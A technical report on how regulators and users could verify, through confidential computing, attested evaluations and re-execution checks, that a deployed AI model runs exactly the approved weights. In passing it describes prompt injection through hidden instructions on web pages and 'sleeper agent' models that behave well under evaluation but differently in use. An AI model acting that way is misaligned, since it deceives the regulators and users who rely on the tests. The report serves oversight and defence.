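The simplest fix would be to put the weights into the image that the processor measures. *Bilateral Protection* did this with its small base model, Qwen3-0.6B, by placing the model's files in a read-only image that the boot measurements cover. Tinfoil decided against this approach for models hundreds of times larger because every model would need its own complete virtual machine image, even though most of the contents would be identical.

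Its system, Modelwrap, measures the root of the model's Merkle tree instead. Modelwrap writes the 32-byte root hash into the kernel command line, a short line of settings that Linux receives at startup, and the measurement covers that line. As the serving program reads the weights from disk, dm-verity checks every block against the root. If a block doesn't match, the program gets a read error instead of the data. The serving program needs no changes. Android phones have used dm-verity to detect tampering with their system files since 2013.

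A checker who knows the registered root hash can compute the expected measurement. If the signed report contains that value, the server started with software that accepts only the registered weights from the model disk. The measurement has to cover both dm-verity, which enforces the root hash, and the root hash itself, which the operator could otherwise choose later.

This also works for a secret model. The operator builds the image from its own weights and the root hash appears in the report, so users can confirm that they get the same model every time, although they can't tell from the hash what kind of model it is. The operator in the previous section, which verified one folder and served users from another, would now fail, provided that the measured software has no other way to load a model. If the software can also fetch weights over the network, the disk check proves much less, so an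 auditor reading the source code should look for this first.

### Server code that reports the hash

Another design leaves the boot measurement unchanged and has the server program hash the weights as it loads them. A TDX report has a 64-byte field that the software can fill, and the processor signs that field along with the measurement. The program can put the digest there, either directly or as part of a longer record that it hashes down to 64 bytes.

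*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) applies this approach in a prototype for regulators. Under the EU's AI Act, member states are to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI systems under supervision before release, and the authorities must protect trade secrets. The prototype runs the AI system inside TDX and an H100 and includes a hash of the weights in its signed evidence. Several regulators can check the same evidence without trusting one another or seeing the weights. However, the prototype runs models with openly published weights, so it has not yet had to protect valuable secret ones. Its security assumptions also exclude physical attacks.

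The processor signs whatever the program puts in the field, so the fingerprint is reliable only if the measured code reports it correctly. A program could be written to hash the approved file and then load another, or it could do so by accident if it reopens the file after checking it. *Bilateral Protection* avoids the accidental case by building the model from the same bytes it has just hashed. Its experiments found that this precaution matters where someone can write to the disk, but that a loader that reopened the file was just as safe on a read-only image. A regulator could accept either arrangement, but would have to check the code to see which one the server uses.

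With Modelwrap, the expected measurement changes with every model because the root is part of the boot settings. A program that reports the digest separately has the same measurement for all models, so a regulator can approve the code once and then compare only the digest whenever the operator registers new weights. However, this design relies on the program's own loading code to do what Modelwrap leaves to a widely used part of Linux.

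### Keys for approved servers only

The operator can also release the weights' decryption key only to a server that passes attestation, as in OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest. *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (Imran Siddique of OPAQUE, Agentic AI Foundation, September 2026) describes a manifest that identifies the weights and lists the measurements of servers allowed to decrypt them. The developer and the custodian who runs the service that holds the key sign the manifest.

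When a server starts, it asks the key service for a single-use challenge. It also creates a temporary key pair and has the hardware sign a report that covers the challenge, the server's measurement and the temporary public key. If the policy requires a GPU, the server sends the GPU's evidence too. The key service checks all of this against the manifest, encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key, and sends it back. Someone who forwarded another server's report would receive a message that only the other server could read.

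In the public example, the service releases a key when it receives an approved measurement. It refuses when it receives the measurement of a modified server, because that value is not on the list. Both the example and the public tests use artificial evidence. Help Net Security reports that the example runs the key service and the server in one ordinary Python process, and that the 91 tests skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. By its own account, OPAQUE also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds.

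A more basic limit of key release is that it can't enforce a freezing rule on a developer that runs its own service. The developer already has the unencrypted weights of every version, so it can load an unapproved model without requesting a key. Key release does restrain a cloud company or a customer who hosts someone else's model, because it controls which software can open the approved weights. To show a regulator which weights the developer's software has opened, the report must also contain the weights' hash, added by one of the two methods above.

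The key service can still help the regulator, because it can record every request. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each use of the key so that the developer can trace illicit use. A regulator with access to the same log could see how many servers have opened the approved version, and when. The regulator would also have to ask where the service runs, because the paper warns that if a developer keeps the key with its cloud provider, an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account needs only one edit to the access policy to decrypt the weights.

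### After the weights reach the GPU

dm-verity no longer protects the weights once they are in GPU memory, because it only checks data as it is read from disk. After that, the hardware's isolation prevents the host from accessing the weights, but the software inside the isolated environment must also contain no way to change them.

The second condition often fails in ordinary serving programs. Many can attach an adapter or replace the weights while the server is running, which helps developers test a model between short rounds of training. If the measured image includes such a function and the operator can still call it, the operator can change the model after loading, and every later attestation will show the same measurement. The Agentic AI Foundation's article makes a similar point about secrecy, that an attested program can still export weights if it has an approved function for doing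 so. Continual learning would be the extreme case, because the weights would change all day while the measurement stayed the same.

*Bilateral Protection* shows what is needed to close these routes. Its server accepts the key for one adapter and rejects any second delivery that would overwrite the model. The program runs without administrator rights. The researchers disabled interactive consoles and the cloud provider's management tools, and they restricted the functions that load new parts into the operating system, replace it, or inspect a running program. For their experiments, they built a separate server image that could switch the adapter on and off. Its measurement is different, so a checker can tell it from the production server.

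The same experiments show how a server can load the right adapter without using it. For each part of the model that the adapter modifies, the server computes

output = *W*·*h* + λ·*B*·*A*·*h*

where *h* is the input to that part, *W* contains the main weights, *A* and *B* are the adapter's two small matrices, and λ is a scale. The approved setting was λ = 2. With λ = 0, the adapter is in memory with the correct hash and contributes nothing. The reverse would also work, if an operator registered a model with the adapter switched off and turned it on later. An authority that approves a model with an adapter has to fix the scale along with the weights.

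Hashing the weights again during use, as AttestLLM does, would detect an update the auditors had missed, but only if the operator cannot also change the hashing code.

### What reaches the model as text

An operator can add other text to a user's question besides the system prompt. The operator may keep a memory store, a database of notes about each user, and add the relevant notes to each question. It may also have the server retrieve documents or search the web before the model answers. An operator could change a frozen model's behaviour considerably by rewriting these texts.

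KNOX addresses a related attack in which the model runs exactly as approved. The attacker can alter only the outside sources that an AI agent reads, for example by hiding instructions on a web page, and uses them to make the agent take actions its user never asked for. KNOX therefore draws up a signed list of permitted actions for each task, checks every action against the list before the agent carries it out, and adds the outcome to a signed record.

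A freezing rule could treat the inputs differently. The system prompt is short and the same for many users, so the server can include its hash in the signed report. The authority can also require that the code that retrieves documents and uses the memory store stay within the measured image. It cannot freeze the stored notes without defeating their purpose, so the most it can do is require the operator to record what the server added to each question.

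### From the server to the answer

An operator could pass on the reports of one approved server and answer users from ordinary ones. To prevent this, the server generates a key pair inside the trusted environment and includes the public key in the signed report. *Bilateral Protection* combines it with other details of the connection:

*d* = SHA-512(*p*, *n*, *K*, *s*, *r*, *w*, H(*L*))

Here *p* identifies the protocol, *n* is the challenge, *K* is the public key of the encrypted connection, *s* numbers the session, *r* gives the role of the party asking, *w* names the application, and *L* is the boot log. The result, *d*, is 64 bytes long and fills the free field in the TDX report. The checker's computer recalculates *d* using its own challenge and the key the connection actually uses. An ordinary server that presents a copied report has a different key, so the two values differ. If it forwards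 the encrypted traffic to the approved server, the approved server answers the question, as the checker intended.

This convinces the person at the other end of the connection while it is open. It does not help a user who saves an answer and shows it to a regulator a month later, because encrypting a connection does not sign the text sent over it. To make a saved answer verifiable, the server has to sign it together with the question and the model's hash, as *Trusted Model Environment* proposes. The hardware can certify a signing key once, and the key never leaves the trusted environment. The server can then sign answers with that key in ordinary software, without a new hardware report each time.

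The AI company Cohere began offering something close to this in September 2026. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, quotes Cohere's director of serving inference as saying that every inference returns an attestation report, which customers can use to verify the hardware, software and security policies. Kerner adds that it is not entirely clear whether verification happens on every request or only once, when the environment starts. If it happens only once and customers receive the same report with every answer, they still need something that links the report to each answer, such as a signature or a key bound to the connection.

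Auditors should also confirm that the approved program computes the answers itself, because a program that forwarded questions to another company's model and signed the replies would pass every check described so far. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic limits this risk by allowing the protected program to communicate only through a predefined channel to its host, but an auditor would still have to check what the program sends through that channel.

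### How often to repeat the check

NVIDIA says the attestation handshake typically happens once, at startup. Requesting a new report later does not reveal a change to the weights in memory, because the launch measurement stays the same while the machine runs. A new report is still useful because, since the last check, the operator may have restarted the server with different software or added new servers, or the chip maker may have announced a flaw in the firmware.

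*Bilateral Protection* repeats the full procedure on every new connection and limits how long each connection lasts. The Weight Custody Manifest requires a server to renew its authorisation on a set schedule, or else stop serving and erase its key. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's article, the operator has to build this into its own serving software, since the sample code cannot guarantee that a real machine has wiped its memory.

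A regulator could reasonably ask for a report from each server every time it starts and after every serious security notice, and make unannounced connections by the route that customers use. If it connected only through a special address, the operator would know which server had to pass the check. Tinfoil goes further and has its customers' software verify the server automatically. If thousands of customers each check the server they reach, an operator would have trouble keeping unapproved machines behind the same address.

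### What attested serving costs

Most of Modelwrap's additional work happens before the server answers requests. An operator spends a few minutes packaging a large model, and the server takes about 80% longer to load the weights, which it usually does once per start. Tinfoil measured this slowdown in the worst case, on fast drives with no part of the model already in memory. A newer version of Linux speeds up verified reads by roughly 35%, but Tinfoil had not yet adopted it.

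The cost of running in confidential mode varies more, as the published tests show.

| Test | Hardware and model | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights | 4–8% less throughput |
| Chrapek and colleagues | TDX on one CPU, no GPU, Llama 2 | About 5–10% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 with 229 billion weights | About 1.5% |
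| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, same model | 2.8% and 3.6% in two sets of runs |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard serving software | 35–39% |
| NVIDIA (its own product) | HGX B300, Qwen3.5 with 397 billion weights | 1–7.5% less throughput |

Encrypted communication explains the wide range in the Blackwell results. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that it causes nearly all the delay, while the GPUs do their arithmetic at full speed. In confidential mode, each handover of work from the CPU to the GPU takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. A synthetic test that handed over 181 small pieces of work per step took 2.4 times as long in this mode, but only 4% longer when each step was packaged as one piece. Similar changes to the serving software reduced the penalty on a single GPU from 35–39% to below 1%.

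Traffic between GPUs adds overhead that such changes cannot remove, which is why the result is worse for eight GPUs than for four, and why training on eight GPUs had an overhead of 10 to 13%. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, compared each pair of runs on the same machine with the same disks. They assumed the hardware was secure and did not measure attestation, startup or traffic between machines.

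NVIDIA sells the hardware, and its figures cover one model on one set of software. It announced performance of up to 98% of normal, which is close to the best result in its table. The worst was a loss of 7.5%, with 128 simultaneous requests and inputs of 1,024 tokens. Even so, NVIDIA's range is consistent with the independent H100 measurements, and a well-tuned service would probably lose only a few per cent.

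*Bilateral Protection* measured the overhead its checks add to a server already running inside TDX. Over 12 starts, the protected service took 0.94% longer than the same model running directly in the same environment. The model was tiny and ran on a CPU, so the figure is weak evidence about a large service. The two versions gave identical answers to all 400 test dialogues. The extra computation is therefore unlikely to be what keeps large operators from offering attestation. Rebuilding the serving software and opening it to auditors may be a bigger obstacle, especially for a company such as Anthropic that runs one model on several makers' chips and would need evidence from each.

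### Who offers it

Several cloud companies rent out the necessary machines. Microsoft and Google both offer confidential H100s, according to Chrapek and colleagues, and Google Cloud has added Blackwell GPUs with AMD processors. CoreWeave offers attestation of its infrastructure and plans to extend confidential computing to NVIDIA's next-generation Rubin GPUs, which it expects to have in the last quarter of 2026. Customers still have to tie the weights to the attestation report. Tinfoil does this for open models and for models that customers bring themselves.

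Cohere goes further than most companies that develop their own models. Its service runs on TDX or SEV-SNP with NVIDIA GPUs, and it plans to publish the full serving code for auditors to examine. It registers its reference values with Intel's Trust Authority, which compares each virtual machine with them at startup. Customers who rely on Trust Authority trust Intel for the comparison as well as for the processor. Cohere does not list weights among the things customers can verify, and it advertises the service as protection for customers' data.

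There is less evidence for the best-known closed models. Google serves Gemini models on its own TPU chips in Private AI Compute. For the initial release, it relied on an external auditor, NCC Group, to validate the design, and it promised further attestation that would allow deeper independent verification. NCC Group (2025) noted that it had only partly reviewed some components, including the attestation and encryption between the services that receive requests and the component that runs the model. Someone checking the weights would most want to examine that link.

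Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* is a research paper on the company's work with Pattern Labs and does not announce a service that customers can check. The security company Fortanix (2026) claims that its product lets enterprises run proprietary models from frontier laboratories on their own premises, with attestation before anything is unlocked. Its press release names over twenty supporting companies, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

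Phala's *Claude Opus 4.8*, a reseller's catalogue page, lists Anthropic's model with "Intel TDX" under attestation and Phala as the provider. TDX could be attesting only a relay on Phala's machines that forwards questions to Anthropic. A customer could then verify which relay handled a question, but not which weights Claude was running. The attestation report would need to contain a hash that Anthropic had registered for the model to count as evidence for a freezing rule.

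None of these services lets an outsider match a running GPT, Claude or Gemini model to a registered fingerprint. That may change soon. The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* estimates a roughly 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds, built on this kind of hardware, by mid-2027. They would be meant to keep users' data private and protect weights from theft. Neither purpose requires the operator to tell users which weights are running, so a regulator that wanted the hash in the report would have to ask for it.

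## Linking the fingerprint to the safety tests without showing the weights

Even when a server attests that a secret model's weights match the registered hash, the regulator has only the developer's word that the safety testers examined the same weights.

Sadeghi and Stüble raised this problem for computers in 2004, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, which criticised the attestation functions specified by an industry body. They argued that someone checking a computer remotely cares about a program's properties, such as whether it is secure, and not about which exact file is running. As Imamura puts their point, a file's digest "is just an identifier, not a semantic guarantee".

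In early versions of property-based attestation, a trusted certifier inspected a program and vouched that software with its hash had a certain property. This works badly for a secret model, since the operator would have to show the model to the certifier. Imamura adds that such a certificate proves that the certifier signed it but not that any inspection took place. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can replace the certifier by running the tests on the weights, and the processor then signs the model's hash together with the scores.

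### One chain from the tests to the server

Suppose a model has secret weights *W*. Before approving it, the authority wants evidence that the model refuses dangerous requests. The authority's test suite *T* consists of 1,000 such requests and the rules for scoring the answers. The authority will approve the model if it refuses at least 950 of the requests.

1. The authority publishes the source code of the program that will run the tests, so anyone can compute the measurement that this program should produce.
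2. The operator starts the program inside a TEE that includes a GPU. The operator and the testers each check its attestation report. The operator then sends *W* and the testers send *T*, encrypted so that only this program can read them.
3. The program computes the digest *h* = H(*W*) and puts the 1,000 requests to the model, which refuses 970. The score is *s* = 970.
4. The program hashes *h*, H(*T*) and *s* together and places the result in the free field of its attestation report, which the processor signs. It releases *h*, H(*T*), *s* and the report, but neither *W* nor *T*.
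5. The authority checks the signature and the measurement, recalculates the combined hash, and confirms that H(*T*) belongs to the suite it prescribed. It then registers *h*.
6. Months later, a checker obtains an attested digest from the deployed server, by one of the methods in the previous section. If it equals *h*, the server loaded the weights that refused 970 of the 1,000 requests.

An operator could try to break this chain by deploying a later version of the model, but the server would report a different digest, for which no test record exists. If the operator changed a score of 900 to 970, the combined hash would no longer match the signed one. A test program that always reported 970 would have a different measurement. Using a safer model's record would not work either, because that record contains the safer model's digest.

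The score depends on the system prompt, the tokenizer and the sampling settings as well as *W*, so the signed record should include hashes of them too. A different system prompt, for example, might reduce the number of refusals from 970 to 900. If another AI model grades the answers, as in some benchmarks, *T* should also include that model's weights.

### Attestable Audits on Amazon's servers

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a chain much like this one. The testers show their code and questions only to the regulator, and the operator shows its weights to nobody. The test code runs in a sandbox, a closed-off area inside the TEE, so a malicious test cannot tamper with the program that does the hashing and signing. The sandbox returns a single aggregate result, which also limits how much information about the weights a tester can smuggle out. The signed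 record goes into a transparency log.

When a public server starts, it downloads the test record from the log, hashes the weights that the operator sends, and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the one in the record. This would also catch an operator who loaded the wrong version by mistake. Each reply comes with an attestation that links the model's hash, the question, the answer and the test result. A user who receives a harmful answer could take it and the attestation to the regulator as evidence that the tests missed something.

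Anyone implementing the design should follow the paper's description rather than its pseudocode. The audit pseudocode signs the hashes of the model and the tests but not the result, so someone could attach a different score to a genuine signature.

The researchers tested a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines on Amazon's servers. The enclaves had no access to a GPU. To fit Llama-3.1-8B into memory, the researchers stored it at four bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice questions, summaries and toxic conversations, and repeated the tests on three machines without enclaves.

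| Machine | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, four CPU cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, eight CPU cores | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| No enclave, L40S GPU, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 |

According to the paper's table, the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as CPU inference and about 48 times as much as GPU inference. The paper's summary also gives 2.2 for the CPU, but it gives 21.7 for the GPU, which is the ratio between the ordinary four-core machine and the GPU. At the enclave's speed, a test suite that produced a million tokens would take more than six days, compared with less than an hour and a half on the GPU.

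Most of this overhead comes from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected that confidential GPUs could reduce it to about five times, but the overheads measured in the previous section were mostly a few per cent, which suggests that even this estimate was too high.

A checker who accepts the prototype's records has to trust Amazon, which makes both the hardware and the hypervisor (the software that keeps the virtual machines apart). Schnabl and colleagues suggest running every step on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. This would make the weights harder to keep secret, because a flaw in any one of the platforms could expose them.

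### PAL\*M and tests on a confidential GPU

*Laminator* (2024) was the first software framework for attesting a model's properties with hardware. It runs inside Intel's SGX and handles small classification models. It combines the signed records with certificates from other sources in an "assertion bundle", which could cover facts that no program can compute, such as who wrote the tests. Attested evaluation added at most 0.35% to the running time, according to Asokan's slides on Laminator and its successor, PAL\*M (*Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*).

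*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to language models, using Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. The signed record of an evaluation contains hashes of the model, the tokenizer, the test data and the score, together with the GPU's attestation. Without that attestation, an operator could run the computation on an ordinary GPU and alter the results there.

The test data need special care. AI software often leaves a large dataset on disk and reads records as it needs them, and the operator of the machine controls the disk. It could let the program hash the genuine questions and then substitute easier ones. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it. An ordinary running hash would depend on the reading order, which is often random, so the framework uses a multiset hash:

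*D* = h(*d*₁ ‖ 1) × h(*d*₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(*d*ₙ ‖ *n*) mod *p*

Here *d*ᵢ is record number *i* and *p* is a 2,048-bit prime. Multiplication gives the same result in any order. The index shows whether the disk delivered the record the program asked for.

This protection takes about 2.3 milliseconds per record, which is a larger share of the running time when the records are short. With Llama-3.1-8B, a multiple-choice test took 8.8 minutes instead of 7.8. Loading all the questions into protected memory first cut the overhead from about 11% of the total time to 2.5%. The questions take up less than 30 megabytes, so a regulator could require this. For a translation test that ran for two hours or more, the overhead was at most 0.5% with either method. The paper reports an overhead under 11% for common operations, though a few of its results are slightly higher, including 11.4% for a chat session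 of 50 questions. The comparison machine was already running in TDX, so these figures don't include the overhead of confidential computing itself.

A multiset hash of a dataset does not match the ordinary hash that the dataset's publisher provides. PAL\*M solves this with a "proof of binding", in which a program inside the TEE computes both hashes from the same data and signs the pair. An authority could use the same method for weights. If the test program hashed the weight files but the server reported the root of a Merkle tree, the two values would differ even for identical weights. A signed pair would show that both values came from the same weights.

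The researchers also checked their protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a tool that searches the possible moves of an attacker who can intercept, replay and alter messages. They modelled four cases, with the data in memory or on disk and the outputs public or private, and Tamarin confirmed that the protocol met their security goals in all four. The proof covers the protocol but not its implementation. It assumes that the processor and the measured program work correctly, and it treats the GPU and the virtual machine as a single trusted unit.

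All of PAL\*M's language models had eight billion weights or fewer and ran on one GPU. Tinfoil (2026) reports a test of a much larger model in the confidential containers it sells. The think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights, on eight H200 GPUs in confidential mode, with software attached to inspect the model's internal activity. The overhead was 33–38%, which is higher than is typical of confidential computing but acceptable for a test that runs once per version.

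### Secret serving code

Imamura has so far tested his proposal, attestable audit, only on program code. His prototype runs in SGX on a Microsoft cloud machine. It takes a Python script, checks its syntax, scans it with Bandit, a tool that looks for security weaknesses, and has the processor sign the findings together with the script's hash. The prototype produces certificates, but the part that would check them against a running server is still only a design. The extension to language models is also only a design. In it, a confidential GPU would run a benchmark on secret weights, and the serving code would be open.

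Operators who also want to keep their serving code secret can use the same approach. One program in a TEE compiles the source code and signs the source's hash together with the measurement of the finished server. Another examines the source, for instance for a function that could replace the weights during use, and signs its findings together with the same hash. The checker can then match the deployed server's measurement to the source hash, and the source hash to the findings, without seeing the code. Automated tools may not reliably find such a function in a large codebase, and Imamura leaves each checker to decide how much to rely on a finding.

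An operator could also run the tests on one kind of hardware and serve the model on another, because the checker only compares hashes. In Imamura's design, the deployed machine needs a trustworthy way to report its measurements but does not have to be a TEE. This would suit companies that run one model on chips from several manufacturers, if all the chips load the same weights in the same form. If the weights have to be converted for some chips, each conversion needs its own evidence.

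### Trials with a secret model

The non-profit OpenMined develops PySyft, software that lets participants compute jointly on data they keep private from one another. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a pilot that OpenMined ran with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic in the secure enclave of an H100. Anthropic supplied an open model, GPT-2, as a stand-in for its own, and the institute supplied biology questions from a public dataset. OpenMined concedes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that this pilot fell short of the main goal, since neither side had real secrets to protect.

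In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced that it had tested a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks with OpenMined, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, AVERI and MLCommons. Both the model and the benchmarks were real secrets, and Google DeepMind called the test the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. The US government is also exploring the method. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research on evaluations in which the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential.

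Google DeepMind presented its test as a remedy for benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has already seen the questions. A freezing rule would also need such a test to produce a signed digest of the weights, which a checker could compare with the digest from the public Gemini service.

### Quantised and fine-tuned copies

Operators often test a model at full precision and serve a quantised copy, which has a different hash. The design by Schnabl and colleagues links the two by quantising the model inside a TEE. A program there receives the encrypted weights *W*, produces the quantised weights *W*′, and signs H(*W*) and H(*W*′) together. If a server later reports H(*W*′), a checker can use the signed pair to identify *W* and find its test record.

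PAL\*M's version also signs hashes of the settings and the type of conversion. Quantising Llama-3.1-8B took 813 seconds with these steps and 774 without them, and most of the difference came from hashing the models. For fine-tuning, the record also includes a hash of the training data, and the extra time was at most 2.3% of runs that lasted about three to six hours. Adapters need a hash too, and *Trusted Model Environment* hashes the frozen base weights and the adapter together, so neither can change without changing the hash.

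*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes an earlier system, AICert, that links the data and code used in fine-tuning to the resulting weights. AICert relies on a Trusted Platform Module, a security component found in most servers. The prototype worked only with public data on Microsoft's cloud, no outside party had audited it, and it could not detect poisoned training data.

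A signed conversion proves that *W*′ came from *W*, but the test score was measured on *W*. Schnabl and colleagues propose that an operator whose full model does not fit into a TEE could test the quantised version and treat the result as a valid approximation. Their data support this only weakly. On multiple-choice questions, the four-bit model scored 56.2% and the eight-bit model 57.5%, counting only valid answers. In the toxicity test, the two-, four- and eight-bit versions gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic answers out of 500. With so few toxic answers, the test could easily miss a rise of one percentage point, which would be an increase of nearly half.

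Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour far more than this, since changing it is usually the purpose. A strict rule should therefore require the full test suite for each version the operator serves, and use the conversion record only to document its origin.

### Operators choose what to show

A signed record shows that one run under certain conditions produced a certain score, but not how many other runs failed. Imamura points out that a developer can run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones. Suppose a model's answers vary, so that it has a one-in-ten chance of passing on any run. After twenty private runs, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

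Imamura argues that checkers should prescribe the audits instead of accepting whatever the developer presents. Under a freezing rule, they would set the test suite, the system prompt, the sampling settings and the number of runs before the tests begin. Schnabl and colleagues fixed the seed, the number that starts the random choice of tokens. This reduces the variation between runs, though answers may still differ slightly for the technical reasons described earlier.

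Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that, for individual replies, the checker issue a random number with an expiry date and require it in the signed record. The same method would stop an operator from choosing among months of old test results, but the operator could still run the tests many times before the number expired and report the best result. The testers can prevent this by keeping the questions secret and sending them to only one run. Each run creates new encryption keys, so the operator can't reuse one run's encrypted questions in another. If the program also had to record its start in the transparency log, halting a test that was going badly would leave a start without a result.

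### Bad tests and dishonest models

Signing a score does not make the test a good one. Aguirre and Millet note two ways a developer could game an honestly run test. It could train the model on the test questions, or it could build a model that behaves well during evaluation and differently in use, as Anthropic researchers did in their "sleeper agents" experiment. In the second case, the hash would match and the score would be genuine, but users would still get the harmful behaviour.

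Keeping the test questions secret makes it harder to train on them, but it also keeps the public from judging their quality. The authority could publish the questions when it retires them, so that anyone could check them against the hash in the old record. Deliberate deception is harder to detect with questions alone, which is one reason to let testers inspect the model's internal activity inside the TEE, as Pour Demain did.

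Freezing the model also gives the authority time to improve its tests. If researchers discover a new danger a year after approval, the authority can have the operator run a new test suite on the same weights and attach the result to the same digest. The result immediately applies to every server that reports that digest. If the model changed every week, the authority would have to repeat the tests each time.

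### Who checks the test program

The test program is as open to doubt as the model was at the start. If the authority got the program's expected measurement from the developer, it would again have to trust the developer. Imamura therefore requires that anyone be able to obtain the program or rebuild it from public source code. This does not guarantee that the program is sound, because a malicious compiler could still insert a fault, but outsiders can look for one.

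The requirement does not apply to the questions or to some of the test code. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, a public program does the hashing and signing and runs the testers' secret code in a sandbox. The regulator has seen that code, so it can judge what a score means. Other checkers know only the code's hash, so they have to rely on the regulator's judgment.

Someone with physical access to the machine that runs the tests may be able to extract its processor's signing key and forge signatures. Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral third party, such as a cloud company with no stake in the result, host the machine. The records also become invalid when the chip maker finds a flaw and revokes the firmware version that signed them. The operator must then rerun the tests on an updated machine, so the authority has to keep the test suite and the program for as long as the model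 is in service.

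## Testing answers against the approved weights

A checker can also test the answers that users received, by having a trusted copy of the approved version recompute some of them. This method, re-execution, doesn't need special serving hardware, so it also suits services on chips without a TEE. It could even expose an operator who had forged attestation reports. It has five steps:

1. For every answer, the operator stores the whole input (including the system prompt and any text the server added), the output, the sampling settings and the random seed.
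2. At a fixed interval, such as once a day, the operator hashes these records and publishes the hashes.
3. The checker then picks records at random.
4. The trusted copy confirms that the chosen records match their published hashes, and recomputes the answers.
5. The checker compares the results with the recorded answers.

The operator has to publish the hashes before it learns which records the checker has picked. Otherwise, it could run the chosen questions on the approved version and substitute those answers. Even then, it could leave an unapproved model's answers out of the records. If the service returned a receipt with each answer, users' software could check that the answer is included in the published list. Logging the site's network traffic, a later step, is another way to look for missing records.

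### Why honest reruns differ

Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. For example, with three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A GPU splits long sums into pieces, and the split depends on the chip, the software version and the number of requests in the batch.

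The resulting differences are tiny, but they occasionally change which token the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen model answered the same question 1,000 times, always picking the most probable token, and produced 80 different answers. A checker who only compared texts would often wrongly accuse honest operators of changing the weights.

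The trusted copy can avoid much of this problem by reading the recorded answer instead of writing its own. At each position, it takes the recorded text up to that point and computes which token the approved version would have picked next, so an early difference doesn't affect later comparisons. Reading is also often three to five times faster than writing, because the model can process a finished text all at once.

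### Token-DiFR step by step

At each position, a model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Most current serving software then adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. The seed determines the noise, so a trusted copy with the same seed adds the same noise as the operator's server did.

Karvonen and colleagues built Token-DiFR (for "divergence from reference") on this fact. For each token *i*, the trusted copy computes

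*z*ᵢ = ℓᵢ + *T*·*g*ᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the logit, *T* is the temperature and *g*ᵢ is the noise. If *t̂* is the token with the highest total and *t*\* is the token in the operator's record, the score for that position is

δ = *z*(*t̂*) − *z*(*t*\*)

Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, token A has a logit of 5.0 and noise of 0.3, and token B has 4.6 and 0.9. The totals are 5.3 and 5.5, so the trusted copy selects B. If the record contains B, the score is 0. If it contains A, the score is 0.2, which a small rounding difference might occasionally explain. If it contains a token C with a total of 1.5, the score is 4.0, and rounding is a very unlikely explanation. When the sampling settings rule out the recorded token, the formula gives infinity, so the method caps the score. The checker then averages the scores over many tokens.

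The operator should not choose the seed. Otherwise, it could take an answer from an unapproved model and try seeds until the noise made that answer look as if it came from the approved weights. The checker can supply the seeds, or the rule can set a formula for generating them.

At temperature zero there is no noise, so the check needs no seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this to test five companies that served the open model Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of its advertised 8-bit version. The other three companies' answers diverged more, but two of those companies used an older template for arranging conversations, which probably explains much of the difference. The approved record therefore has to include the template. An operator could cheat on this test by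 using the approved version only for requests at temperature zero.

### Quantisation is easy to detect, but fine-tuning is untested

Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98% of tokens matched exactly between provider and verifier. In their tables, about 99% matched for the two models with eight billion weights, even on different GPUs. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 97% matched when the answers were generated on an A100 and checked on an H200, and 95% matched with different serving software.

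Altered weights can still produce the expected token most of the time. With Llama 3.1 8B, the 8-bit version matched 97% of the time and the 4-bit version 92%. The size of the mismatches is more informative. Only one in a thousand tokens from the approved weights had a mismatch score above 0.12, but one in a hundred from the 4-bit version scored above 1.04.

The paper measures detection by AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from the altered model scores higher than a batch from an honest one. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect test 1. For 4-bit quantisation of the largest model, Token-DiFR's AUC was above 0.999 with 300 tokens. Restricted to false-alarm rates below 1%, the AUC was 0.977 with 300 tokens and 1.000 with 1,000. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory at 8 bits, took several thousand tokens to detect reliably. That change does not alter the weights,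 so a rule that freezes only the weights would permit it.

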